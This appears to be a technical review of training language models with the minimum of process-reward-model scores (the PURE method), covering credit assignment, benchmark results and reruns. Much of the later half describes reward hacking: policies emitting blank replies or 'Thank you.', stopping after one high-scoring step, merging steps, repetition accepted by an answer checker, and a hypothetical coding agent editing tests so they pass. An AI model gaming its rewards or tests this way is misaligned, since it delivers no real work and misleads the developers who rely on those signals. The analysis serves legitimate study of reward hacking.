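This is an exact *reward-to-go* for step $t$, meaning that on average it gives the gradient of the expected minimum. The first step has no running minimum, so its reward-to-go is $M$. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* uses adjusted rewards that add up to the minimum, and summing them from step $t$ on gives the same reward-to-go.

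Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues prove a more general version in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They study tasks such as surveying gorilla nests with a drone, where a second look at the same area adds little. Their method credits each action with the later changes in the objective. The gradient formula holds for any function of the set of visited states, and its baseline can depend on the entire past. When the function is the minimum, each change is $\min(0, r - h)$, and the changes from step $t$ on add up to the expression above.

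A language model that reasons without tools doesn't need the running minimum added to its state. Its state is all the text so far, and the PRM scores each step from the same text, so the text determines the running minimum, although the model would have to infer the scores. With tools, a score may depend on something outside the model's input, such as the contents of a database. The best policy might then require adding the running minimum to that input. The gradient formula would remain correct either way, because only the training program needs the past scores.

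In the three-step example, the adjusted rewards are 0.3, −0.5 and 0, so the exact rewards-to-go are −0.2, −0.5 and 0. PURE's returns are −0.2, −0.2 and 0. After the first step, the two are related by

$$G_t = \min(0,\, F_t - h) + \begin{cases} h & \text{if } F_t < h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PURE therefore adds $h$ whenever step $t$ or a later step lowers the minimum. This is an extra penalty if $h$ is negative, but a bonus for making the response worse if $h$ is positive.

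### Why positive scores reverse the signal

The table compares the credit for the second step of a two-step response. The softmin column uses PURE's training temperature of 0.1.

| First score | Second score | Exact reward-to-go | PURE's return | With the softmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.292 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.600 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
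| −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.439 |

If the first step scores 0.5, a second step that scores 0.9 leaves the minimum unchanged, while one that scores 0.4 lowers it. PURE nevertheless reinforces the 0.4 step far more. The exact formula gives a later step at most 0. PURE also gives 0 to a later step that doesn't lower the minimum, but if a step lowers the minimum to another positive number, PURE gives it that number, so the 0.9 step gets 0 and the 0.4 step gets 0.4.

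Suppose the first step always scores 0.5 and the model writes the 0.9 step with probability $p$ and the 0.4 step otherwise. The expected minimum is $0.5p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.1p$, which has a slope of 0.1 in $p$, so training should raise $p$. PURE's return gives a slope of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the softmin gives 0.016 − 0.292 = −0.276. Training on either would lower $p$ until the model always wrote the worse step.

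Subtracting a baseline can't correct this, because it takes the same amount from both options. Cheng and colleagues also tried PURE with three other ways of estimating advantages, but all three use the same transformed rewards. In this example, a verifiable reward could correct it if the better step raised the probability of a right answer by more than 28 percentage points.

The reversal can occur even when the first step scores well. If the first step scores 0.95, the softmin gives 0.40 to a second step scored 0.99 and 0.56 to a second step scored 0.90.

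Positive scores can also make the softmin favor longer responses. If all $n$ steps have the same score $x$, each transformed reward is $x/n$, and the return of the second step is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,x$$

With a score of 0.6, this is 0.45 in a response with four steps and 0.57 in a response that contains the same step twenty times. The exact reward-to-go is 0 in both cases. The training signal therefore rewards repetition that the minimum objective doesn't reward.

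### What happens when a response contains an error

The direction is right when the PRM finds a mistake. With a first score of −0.5, the larger penalty in the table falls on the step that lowers the minimum, although that penalty, −0.6, is six times the exact value of −0.1. With a first score of 0.5 and a second of −0.6, the second step is still penalized, but by too little.

Cheng and colleagues give an example from a training run in which the model rotates one complex number around another. The first three steps only set out the approach, and the other six carry out the calculation. The step scores can be calculated from the differences between the sums they report.

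| Step | Score | Sum from here on | PURE's return | Exact reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −1.45 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −1.45 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −1.45 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.17 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.17 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |

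The sum reinforces the three introductory steps and discourages the calculation, so a model learns to plan without solving anything. PURE avoids this by discouraging all steps up to the worst one. Cheng and colleagues show the example at a temperature of 1, where the largest penalty falls on step 5, the first incorrect step. But at the training temperature of 0.1, steps 1 to 5 all get −0.66, so the signal does not single out the first error.

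The exact values look strange for a single response. Step 2 has a good score but the heaviest penalty, because the running minimum before it was 0.97 and few responses would keep such a high minimum to the end. The formula is right on average over many responses but can be noisy. A developer could reduce the noise by subtracting an estimate of the final minimum, based on the text so far, instead of the running minimum.

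### The zero point of the scores

The last two rows of the two-step table repeat the first two with 1 subtracted from every score. The exact reward-to-go is the same in both pairs, because $F_t$ and $h$ shift by the same amount. The shift lowers every policy's expected minimum by 1, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The softmin weights don't change either, and the total for the whole response falls by 1. The total can therefore rank finished responses wherever the zero point is. Only its division among the steps depends on the zero point, because PURE gives a fixed 0 to the steps after the worst one.

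PURE's PRM scores each step by subtracting the probability that it is wrong from the probability that it is right. According to its model card, the score lies between −1 and 1, and a score above 0 counts as correct. The minimum is therefore positive only when every step counts as correct. Training is meant to make such responses more common, so the sign problem should affect more responses as training succeeds.

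Many other PRMs never give a negative score. The model card *Qwen2.5 Math PRM 7B* describes a reward between 0 and 1, the probability that a step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also defines its PRM as such a probability and uses it as a reward in reinforcement learning. If a developer put these scores into PURE unchanged, every response would have the sign problem.

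This argument follows from PURE's published equations, but no experiment seems to have measured the effect. Neither Pan and colleagues' summary of PURE nor Zhang's, in a survey that runs to July 2026, mentions it. Zhang gives PURE's value as the expected minimum of the future scores, without the drop to 0 after the worst step. That version would rank the 0.9 step above the 0.4 step, but it would also reward raising later scores when the overall minimum can no longer rise.

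Subtracting 1 from every score is the smallest repair, but it only fixes the sign. Suppose the running minimum is −0.5. One continuation always lowers it to −0.51, and another lowers it to −1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The first has the better expected minimum, −0.51 against −0.55, but PURE favors the second because its average returns for the two are −0.51 and −0.10. The shift also reverses the length effect, because repeated steps with equal negative scores make the second step's return lower.

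A developer can avoid both problems by replacing the softmin with the adjusted rewards: the first score for the first step, then $\min(0, r - h)$ for each later one. The rest of PURE can stay the same if there is no discounting. Giving $M$ to every token would also be exact, but it would penalize the steps after the worst one for an error that no later step can undo.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the PRM only to locate the first error, so they don't have to decide which PRM score should count as zero. They argue that it is hard to tell whether a PRM score is good or bad because steps rarely have a well-defined true score. In a response with a wrong final answer, their method gives some reward to the correct steps before the error and none to the rest.

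PURE, by contrast, discourages those correct steps along with the error. The exact gradient can also do this in any single response, and relies on better responses with the same beginning to offset it. Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 wrong responses and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. These correct beginnings made up 34% of the steps on average. They also had a model continue from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts at 30 competition problems. At least one continuation reached the right answer for eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. However, the model had many more tries the second time, so the correct beginnings may explain only part of the improvement.

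## Experiments with the minimum return in language-model training

Despite the flaws in its credit assignment, PURE worked far better than summing the rewards. Cheng and colleagues used it to train three language models, and all three improved at mathematics. But when the PRM was the only source of reward, the models eventually exploited it. In a later study with other PRMs, this sometimes happened much sooner.

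### PURE's training runs

The three base models were Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained on about 8,000 of the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. The PRM was another copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual solution steps. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution. The best PRM in the benchmark's original report had scored 56.5.

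Cheng and colleagues compared five training signals. When they combined the process reward model (PRM) with a verifiable reward, only a tenth of the problems had a known answer, and the PRM alone judged the rest.

| Training signal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sum of PRM scores | Collapse at step 25 |
| Sum of PRM scores and verifiable reward | Collapse at step 25 |
| Minimum of PRM scores | Exploit at about step 270 |
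| Minimum of PRM scores and verifiable reward | Stable |
| Verifiable reward only | Stable |

By step 80, the models trained on a sum averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The model trained on the minimum alone improved for over 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues also logged whether its answers were correct, but did not use this in training. At about step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward rose. They saw this pattern in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone and call it inevitable in that setting.

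The PRM sped up learning. The minimum-return runs needed about 30% as many steps as the run with only verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. Larger steps don't explain this, since the PRM-only runs used half the learning rate of the others. The comparison doesn't account for the human labels needed to train the PRM.

### How much depends on one benchmark

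The paper's best result is an average of 53.3%, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the minimum return and verifiable rewards together. Most of its lead comes from AMC23, a small set of competition problems. Every AMC23 score Cheng and colleagues report for their own models is a multiple of 2.5 points, which implies that the set has 40 problems.

The combined method scored 82.5% on AMC23 (33 of 40 problems). The PRM alone and the verifiable reward alone each scored 60% (24 problems). The table shows the averages with and without this benchmark.

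| Base model | Benchmarks | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All five | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without AMC23 | 37.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without AMC23 | 35.2 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | All five | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
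| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Without AMC23 | 31.9 | 37.9 | 37.0 | 40.4 |

(The paper prints 49.3 as the five-benchmark average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the PRM only, but the five scores beside it average 48.3. An AMC23 score of 65% would give 49.3, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.)

Without AMC23, the combined method's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B shrinks from 5 points to less than 1. Two outside models in the same comparison then score slightly higher than the combined method. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on verifiable rewards, averages 46.3, and Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which uses another kind of PRM, averages 46.7.

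A gain of 9 AMC23 problems would be unlikely to arise by chance if this were the only comparison. The difference is 22.5 points, and its standard error would be about 10 points if the two scores were independent. But the paper reports nine trained models, uses the best saved checkpoint from each run and does not report variation across random seeds, so one outlier among the results is not surprising. Adding verifiable rewards to the PRM raised the AMC23 score by only 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and not at all for Qwen2.5-7B.

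Those two models provide better evidence for the combination. With AMC23 excluded, the combination still beats the PRM alone by about 2.5 points and the verifiable reward alone by about 3.5.

### Whether the minimum itself prevents the collapse

Cheng and colleagues mention two possible reasons why the summed runs collapsed so early. The summed rewards may have been too large, or they may have assigned credit wrongly, as in the complex-number example, where the sum discouraged the actual calculation.

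Dividing each sum by the number of steps would distinguish between these explanations, because it makes the credit smaller without changing its pattern within a response. If training still collapsed, the size of the credit would not be the main problem. The paper doesn't report this experiment, so its results can't show that the minimum works better than any other bounded return.

Cheng and colleagues also compared softmin temperatures. At a very high temperature, the softmin gives every step the same weight, and the transformed rewards add up to the mean. At a temperature of 1, the total for the nine-step complex-number example is −0.14, slightly closer to the mean of 0.28 than to the minimum of −0.70. Training at this temperature still improved Qwen2.5-7B from 38.6% to 42.8%, the same result as at 0.01, where the total is almost exactly the minimum. Checkpoints were saved every 50 steps,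 so this run must still have been performing well at step 50 or a later checkpoint.

A return about halfway between the mean and the minimum therefore seems enough to avoid an early collapse. The evidence is only suggestive, because the run also used verifiable rewards and a different base model from the summed runs. A bounded return can still fail, but more slowly. ScalePRM's step average was bounded, and its model learned to split solutions into more and more steps.

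The size of the sum could also explain why verifiable rewards didn't keep training on the summed return from failing. In the complex-number example, the PRM scores add up to 2.54 although the answer is wrong. The verifiable reward for a correct answer is only 1 higher than for a wrong one, and nine out of ten problems had no verifiable reward.

Cheng and colleagues also doubled the PRM rewards in a combined run with the minimum return, and training collapsed at step 365. They blame the collapse on long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, so the run doesn't show whether larger rewards are harmful in themselves.

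An earlier study, *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), compared returns more directly. It trained a separate model with each of the average, product, maximum and minimum of the PRM scores as the reward for a whole response. It didn't test the sum, however, so it can't show whether a bounded return would have prevented PURE's early collapse.

### A rerun with other reward models

Gadetsky and colleagues at EPFL reran PURE in 2026 with two PRMs they had trained from the same 14-billion-parameter language model on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels. The unsupervised PRM learned without labels to predict where the first error in a solution was most likely to be, according to the original language model's probabilities. The language model assessed about 13 solutions at a time, because its assessments are more reliable when it can compare solutions.

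Gadetsky and colleagues trained the same three base models with PURE's code and a softmin temperature of 0.1. They ran each combination for 532 steps with three random seeds.

| Base model | Supervised PRM | Supervised PRM and verifiable reward | Unsupervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM and verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exploit before step 50 | Exploit | None seen | None seen |
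| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Exploit after several hundred steps | Exploit | None seen | None seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exploit at about step 30 | Exploit | Exploit at about step 100 | Exploit |

These results correct PURE's in two ways. Exploitation isn't inevitable with a PRM alone, at least within 532 steps, because two models finished training on the unsupervised PRM without any sign of it. The minimum return also doesn't reliably delay exploitation. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exploitation began less than a fifth as far into training with the supervised PRM as with PURE's own PRM, although both PRMs learned from human labels in PRM800K.

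Several differences could explain the gap. Gadetsky and colleagues started from a general model rather than a mathematics model, and they used PURE's higher learning rate for all runs. Their PRMs also never give negative scores, so PURE's credit assignment could favor the worse of two steps unless they shifted the scores.

Verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent any of the three base models from exploiting the supervised PRM. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exploitation came earlier with verifiable rewards than without them. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a different weight or a larger share of problems with known answers might help.

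They also looked for the source of the unsupervised PRM's robustness. They used it to label the PRM800K solutions, trained a new PRM on those labels with ordinary supervised learning, and used the new PRM to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model still exploited the reward, but it did so by writing a full solution as a single step rather than by giving empty responses, as it had with the PRM trained on human labels. This suggests that which exploit appears depends more on the labels than on the training method.

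*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also found that robustness depends on the reward model. With two common kinds of PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the responses became repetitive. This didn't happen with a reward model that tied each step's reward to the final outcome.

The rerun also allows a fairer assessment of PURE's accuracy. Both studies tested their models on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which are much larger than AMC23. The rerun results in the table are those with the unsupervised PRM.

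| Base model | Study | PRM only | Verifiable reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Cheng and colleagues | 54.9 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gadetsky and colleagues | 54.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Cheng and colleagues | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gadetsky and colleagues | 47.3 | 43.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cheng and colleagues | 51.5 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
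| Qwen2.5-7B | Gadetsky and colleagues | 48.6 | 47.7 | 48.2 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two studies agree closely. Training on the minimum of the PRM scores is about 2 points better than training on verifiable rewards, and combining the two rewards adds nothing. For the other two models, only Cheng and colleagues found a benefit from combining the rewards. The rerun's figures are more reliable because they are averages over seeds. But where a model exploited its reward, they come from the last checkpoint before that happened, so they show what a developer could get by stopping training in time.

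Gadetsky and colleagues didn't train on a sum, so the evidence that language-model training lasts longer with a minimum than with a sum still comes mainly from PURE's runs.

Two surveys describe PURE more favorably than this evidence supports. Pan and colleagues write that it "solves" the problem of high-reward steps making up for incorrect ones and that it suppresses reward hacking with minimal supervision. The objective rules out that kind of compensation, but the policies found other exploits, and PURE's PRM needed human labels for individual steps. Zhang credits PURE with a theoretical analysis showing that it makes process rewards better calibrated and reduces overoptimization. The paper's analysis consists of a bound on the range of the return and one worked example, and PURE can't improve the PRM's calibration because it doesn't retrain the PRM during reinforcement learning.

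### Process rewards in agents

PURE and its rerun both used mathematics problems, and nobody seems to have published a run that trains a tool-using agent with a minimum return. Agents do exploit process rewards, though. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos, with an outcome reward for the finished result and a process reward for the quality of each turn. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a result.

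The remedy was to reduce the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent then averaged 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained only on outcomes. The process reward therefore added little to the final score, although it encouraged longer reasoning and more frequent reflection.

A minimum might have solved half of this problem, because extra turns can't raise it and the agent would have had no reason to keep inspecting the video. But an agent that stops early may not have taken any bad turns, so its minimum could still be high. The outcome reward would have to penalize the missing result.

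### Ranking finished responses by their lowest score

Cheng and colleagues also tested their PRM in best-of-N selection, scoring each response by the softmin total instead of the exact minimum. With 1,024 responses per problem, this method achieved 62.6% accuracy on MATH and 91.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Choosing the most common answer achieved 57.4% and 89.7%.

The minimum isn't the best choice for every PRM, however. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared it with the product and the last-step score and found that the last-step score did best, whereas earlier work had favored the minimum. The paper attributes this difference to its PRM, which was trained on estimated chances of success instead of labels for correct and incorrect steps.

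*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) supports this explanation. The last-step score did rather poorly with PRMs trained on the human labels of PRM800K but much better with PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels estimate the chance of success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* finds the same division and adds that these estimates shouldn't be multiplied, because those for different steps depend on each other. PURE's PRM was trained on PRM800K, so it suits a minimum. A developer who used a success-estimating PRM in PURE would have less reason to expect good results.

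The choice of how to combine step scores doesn't always matter much. Gadetsky and colleagues used their unsupervised PRM to pick the best of eight responses from each of four language models. The product and the last-step score were within 0.2 points of each other for three models, and the last-step score was 1 point better for the fourth, although the product should have had an advantage because this PRM judges whether steps are correct.

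In a test with images as well as text, *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five ways of combining step scores and found that the geometric mean was best or close to best. The geometric mean is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores. It penalizes a low score heavily, but unlike the product, it doesn't penalize a response merely for having many steps.

The geometric mean is an attractive compromise for ranking, but in training a model could raise it by adding high-scoring steps to dilute a bad one. A response with one step scored 0.1 and ten scored 0.9 has a geometric mean of 0.74. Ten more steps scored 0.9 raise this to 0.81, while the minimum stays at 0.1.

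*SCAN* (2025) added up the minimums of all responses that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This weighted vote did better than choosing the single response with the highest minimum. Suppose three responses give the answer 12, with minimums of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one gives 15, with a minimum of 0.9. The vote selects 12, with a total of 1.3. One very high minimum may be the PRM's mistake, and responses that the PRM overrates by mistake are less likely to share an answer.

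Training on the minimum has no such safeguard. If the PRM gives a bad response a very high minimum, training makes that response more common. Good results in best-of-N selection are therefore a poor guide to how long a PRM will last in training. Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised and unsupervised PRMs had almost the same average accuracy when picking the best of eight responses (60.0% and 60.1%). When used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the supervised PRM failed within 50 steps, while the unsupervised one lasted to the end.

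### Training a reward model on the weakest link

The minimum can also help to train the PRM itself. Checking a final answer costs less than paying people to label every step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained PRMs using only the correctness of final answers. They assumed that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong.

For each step $t$, their PRM predicts the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by that point. The most direct way to apply the assumption is to take the highest $p_t$ as the prediction for the whole solution and compare it with the correctness of the answer. This is equivalent to taking the lowest probability that the solution is still correct.

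This approach failed in practice. The PRM learned to give almost every early step an error probability near 0 and to judge the solution only at the last step. At that point its input includes the entire solution, so it can predict whether the answer is right without locating the error. Its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed.

Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

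$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

This is PURE's softmin in another form. If $q_t = 1 - p_t$ is the probability that the solution is still correct, then $\hat{p}$ is 1 minus the softmin of the $q_t$ at temperature $\alpha$. Every step gets some weight, so the PRM must account for the early ones too.

In their main experiments $\alpha$ is 1, so the average only loosely approximates the score of the worst step. Suppose a solution has five steps and the PRM is certain that only the last contains an error. The maximum is 1, the plain average is 0.2, and the formula gives 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the formula gives 0.97.

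When trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, this PRM averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the best of five other methods that avoid human step labels. Its advantage came from the easier problems, and another method scored higher on the two hardest of the four sets. With a smaller Llama model, the lead was wider, at 37.6 to 30.9. In best-of-N selection, the method averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.2% for the next best, but Jia and colleagues ranked the responses by the product of their step scores instead of the minimum.

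In a separate experiment with cleaner labels, Jia and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K, marked each as wrong if people had found any error in it, and discarded the locations of the errors. A PRM trained on these labels with $\alpha = 0.2$ scored 64.3, close to the score of one trained on all the step labels. When they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct", the score fell only to 62.0. Tolerance of such mislabeling matters because language models sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

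The method also worked outside mathematics. On a dataset of reasoning in 14 fields, including law and chemistry, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a PRM trained on every step label. The best $\alpha$ on this dataset was 0.03, so a developer would probably have to tune $\alpha$ for each dataset.

Jia and colleagues haven't yet used these PRMs in reinforcement learning, where they expect reward hacking to be a problem. They suggest retraining the PRM along with the policy, which would take relatively few resources because the method needs only final answers.

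## How policies exploit a minimum return

A policy can raise its minimum return by taking fewer steps, or by taking only steps that the process reward model (PRM) is unlikely to score low, but not by padding or repeating steps. In the extreme case, it writes one safe sentence and stops. PURE's PRM-only runs ended in roughly this way, as did several runs in the EPFL study by Gadetsky and colleagues.

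### Fewer steps and safer steps

Suppose step scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The minimum of $n$ scores is above $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $(1-x)^n$. The expected minimum is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^n\,dx = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

or 0.2 for four steps and 0.1 for nine. Real scores are neither independent nor uniform, but the direction is the same for any scores that vary, because an extra step can lower the minimum and can never raise it.

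Part of this effect is what a designer wants, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. The rest comes from scoring errors. If the PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, a fully correct ten-step solution avoids these errors 82% of the time, and a forty-step one only 45% of the time. A single error then sets the return for the whole solution, whereas in an average over forty steps it would count for a fortieth.

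A policy can reduce this risk by merging several steps into one or by avoiding steps whose scores are uncertain. Suppose a calculation scores 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.2 otherwise, while a vague restatement of the problem always scores 0.7. The calculation has the higher average, 0.83. But the expected minimum of $n$ independent calculations is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9^n$, which drops below 0.7 at four steps, so restatements give a higher expected minimum in solutions of four or more steps.

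The minimum also gives no reward for improving any step but the worst. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, raising the 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the return at 0.2. Raising the 0.2 increases the return only up to 0.5, the next-lowest score. After one step scores very low, the policy gains nothing by doing later steps any better than that one.

### Stopping after a good start

If a PRM scores each step without seeing what follows, and nothing else is rewarded, the best possible response under a minimum return has a single step. The proof takes one line. Let $c$ be the highest score that the PRM gives to any opening step. Then

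$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n) \le r_1 \le c$$

so no response can do better than the opening step that scores $c$, followed by nothing. A full solution can only tie with it, and only if none of its steps scores below $c$.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening step only | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | No |
| Full solution | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 2.65 | 0.80 | Yes |

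The sum ranks these two responses correctly, but when all scores are positive, a policy that maximizes the sum pads its responses because stopping early loses reward. Another score can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so a policy that maximizes the minimum has no reason to pad and has a reason to stop early.

A verifiable reward can make full solutions earn more than stopping after the opening step, but only if enough problems have one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the policy's full solutions are right 80% of the time, and their average minimum is 0.80. If every problem has a known answer, full solutions earn 1.60 on average, while the opening step alone still earns 0.97. If only a tenth of the problems have one, as in PURE, full solutions earn 0.88 and stopping earns more. This may be why verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems didn't protect the models that Gadetsky and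 colleagues trained with their supervised PRM. PURE's own combined run stayed stable, perhaps because the gap between stopping and finishing was smaller there or because the policy never learned the exploit.

### The three exploits that PURE's developers saw

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits, each with a different cause.

**Thinking without solving** appeared under the summed return, which reinforced high-scoring introductory steps. In one example, the model had to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never calculated anything. Cheng and colleagues add that imitating high-scoring patterns isn't always bad, since habits such as backtracking and checking improve reasoning.

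They say that the minimum avoids this exploit, but their own complex-number example suggests that this is only partly true. The three introductory steps of that response would have a sum of 2.71 and a minimum of 0.75 on their own, while the whole response has a sum of 2.54 and a minimum of −0.70. Both returns are therefore higher if the response stops after the introduction, and the difference is much larger for the minimum. The minimum does discourage the introduction within the failed response, but it gives no protection if the model happens to write only an introduction.

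Cheng and colleagues found that the model learned to write its whole response as one step by leaving out the double line breaks that separate steps. They trace this to a baseline they rejected, which subtracted an average reward once for every step. For example, if that average is 0.1 and a response's transformed rewards add up to 0.6, the advantage at the start of the response is 0 with six steps and 0.5 with one.

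The task in the printed example is to find the median to the base of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. The model placed the two equal sides along perpendicular axes and got $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, instead of 30. The PRM could give only one score for the entire text, so it couldn't single out the step with the mistake.

When the PRM was the only source of reward, the model eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This was the most common exploit in those runs. Cheng and colleagues blame the PRM's design, because it reads text in order and so can't take into account that the response ends at the step it is scoring. To fix this, they suggest verifiable rewards or a generative PRM, which writes an assessment before giving a score.

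### What the models wrote in the EPFL study

In an appendix, Gadetsky and colleagues describe what the models wrote after each exploit began. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result depended on the PRM.

| Reward model | Typical response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised PRM | Blank lines or a few words | About 0.65 |
| Unsupervised PRM | One correct opening step | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| PRM trained on the unsupervised PRM's labels | A full solution written as one step | Not given |

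All three base models ended up giving blank or very short replies when trained with the supervised PRM, with or without verifiable rewards. The change was abrupt, with the reward jumping, responses shrinking and the model moving far from its original behavior. In some runs the exploit later changed form. Around step 300 of one run, Qwen2.5-7B began to continue the prompt instead of answering it, for example by adding instructions about when to put the final answer in a box.

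Under the unsupervised PRM, the same model began a solution and stopped. When asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n - 7| = 3$, it stated the two cases, $2n - 7 = 3$ and $2n - 7 = -3$, but solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99. It still gave such replies at step 500, near the end of training.

The PRM's score of 0.65 for a blank reply is an error, but its score of 0.99 for the two cases is reasonable because that step is correct and useful. A perfect judge of individual steps would give the same score, so a better PRM of this kind would not remove the exploit that relies on that step. The exploit works because the objective requires only the absence of bad steps.

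The comparison also shows that Cheng and colleagues' explanation of the empty replies is incomplete. The supervised and unsupervised PRMs have the same design and both read text in order, but only the supervised one gave high scores to blank replies. Reading in order explains why a policy gains by stopping, but not why a blank reply scores well, which Gadetsky and colleagues attribute mainly to the labels.

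PURE's code uses the corrected baseline, so its one-step solutions are evidence that merging has causes besides the rejected one. These solutions may also be the least harmful of these exploits. In the printed example, the model correctly finds that 4 is the largest whole number $n$ with $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{n}{7} < 1$, and confirms that 4 works and 5 doesn't. But a PRM that gives one score to a whole solution acts as an outcome reward model, so the developer loses the step-level feedback that a minimum needs.

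### Repetition that the answer checker accepted

A minimum return removes the reward for repetition but doesn't penalize it, so another reward can determine whether the policy repeats itself. This probably happened in the run that Cheng and colleagues trained with doubled PRM rewards and some verifiable rewards.

They measured repetition by comparing the text after each point in a response with the text after every other point and counting how long the two stayed identical. Up to step 360, the wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than the right ones, and this did no harm. At step 361, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers appeared for the first time. The checker graded only the final answer, so these responses got the full verifiable reward, which made every token in them, including the repeated ones, more probable. Training collapsed within five updates.

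Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses a verifiable reward of 0 instead of 1. This didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the measure couldn't detect. The PRM didn't detect the repetition either, because its training data contained no such patterns. When all scores are positive, PURE's credit assignment gives later steps a slightly higher return in a longer response. This may have made the problem worse, but nobody has tested whether it did.

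### When no step gets a low score

A minimum needs only one low score to expose a bad response, which helps if the PRM misses bad steps independently of one another. If it misses 30% of them, a response with three bad steps has about a 3% chance of going undetected. But training makes the misses correlated, because it favors whatever phrasing raises the scores, and a phrasing that hides one error can usually hide the next. If the PRM overrates every step, the minimum is as inaccurate as the sum.

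The minimum also doesn't help when only the final result gets a score, because a list with one entry has the same sum, minimum and maximum. Suppose a coding agent works for thirty turns and earns 1 if its program passes the tests. If the agent edits the tests so that they always pass, its return is 1 under all three. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes models that cheat on known test cases or write obscure code to hide errors. A minimum could help only if the developer also scored the individual turns and the edit to the tests got a low score.

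In ScalePRM, a recent example from mathematics, the main reward was the PRM's single verdict on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues found that policies exploited this verdict by attaching further solution text to their responses, which they call solution appending. Taking the minimum would have changed nothing, since there was only one verdict. They fixed this with a format check that gave a reward of 0 unless the response had exactly one answer, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

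### The theorem on unhackable proxies

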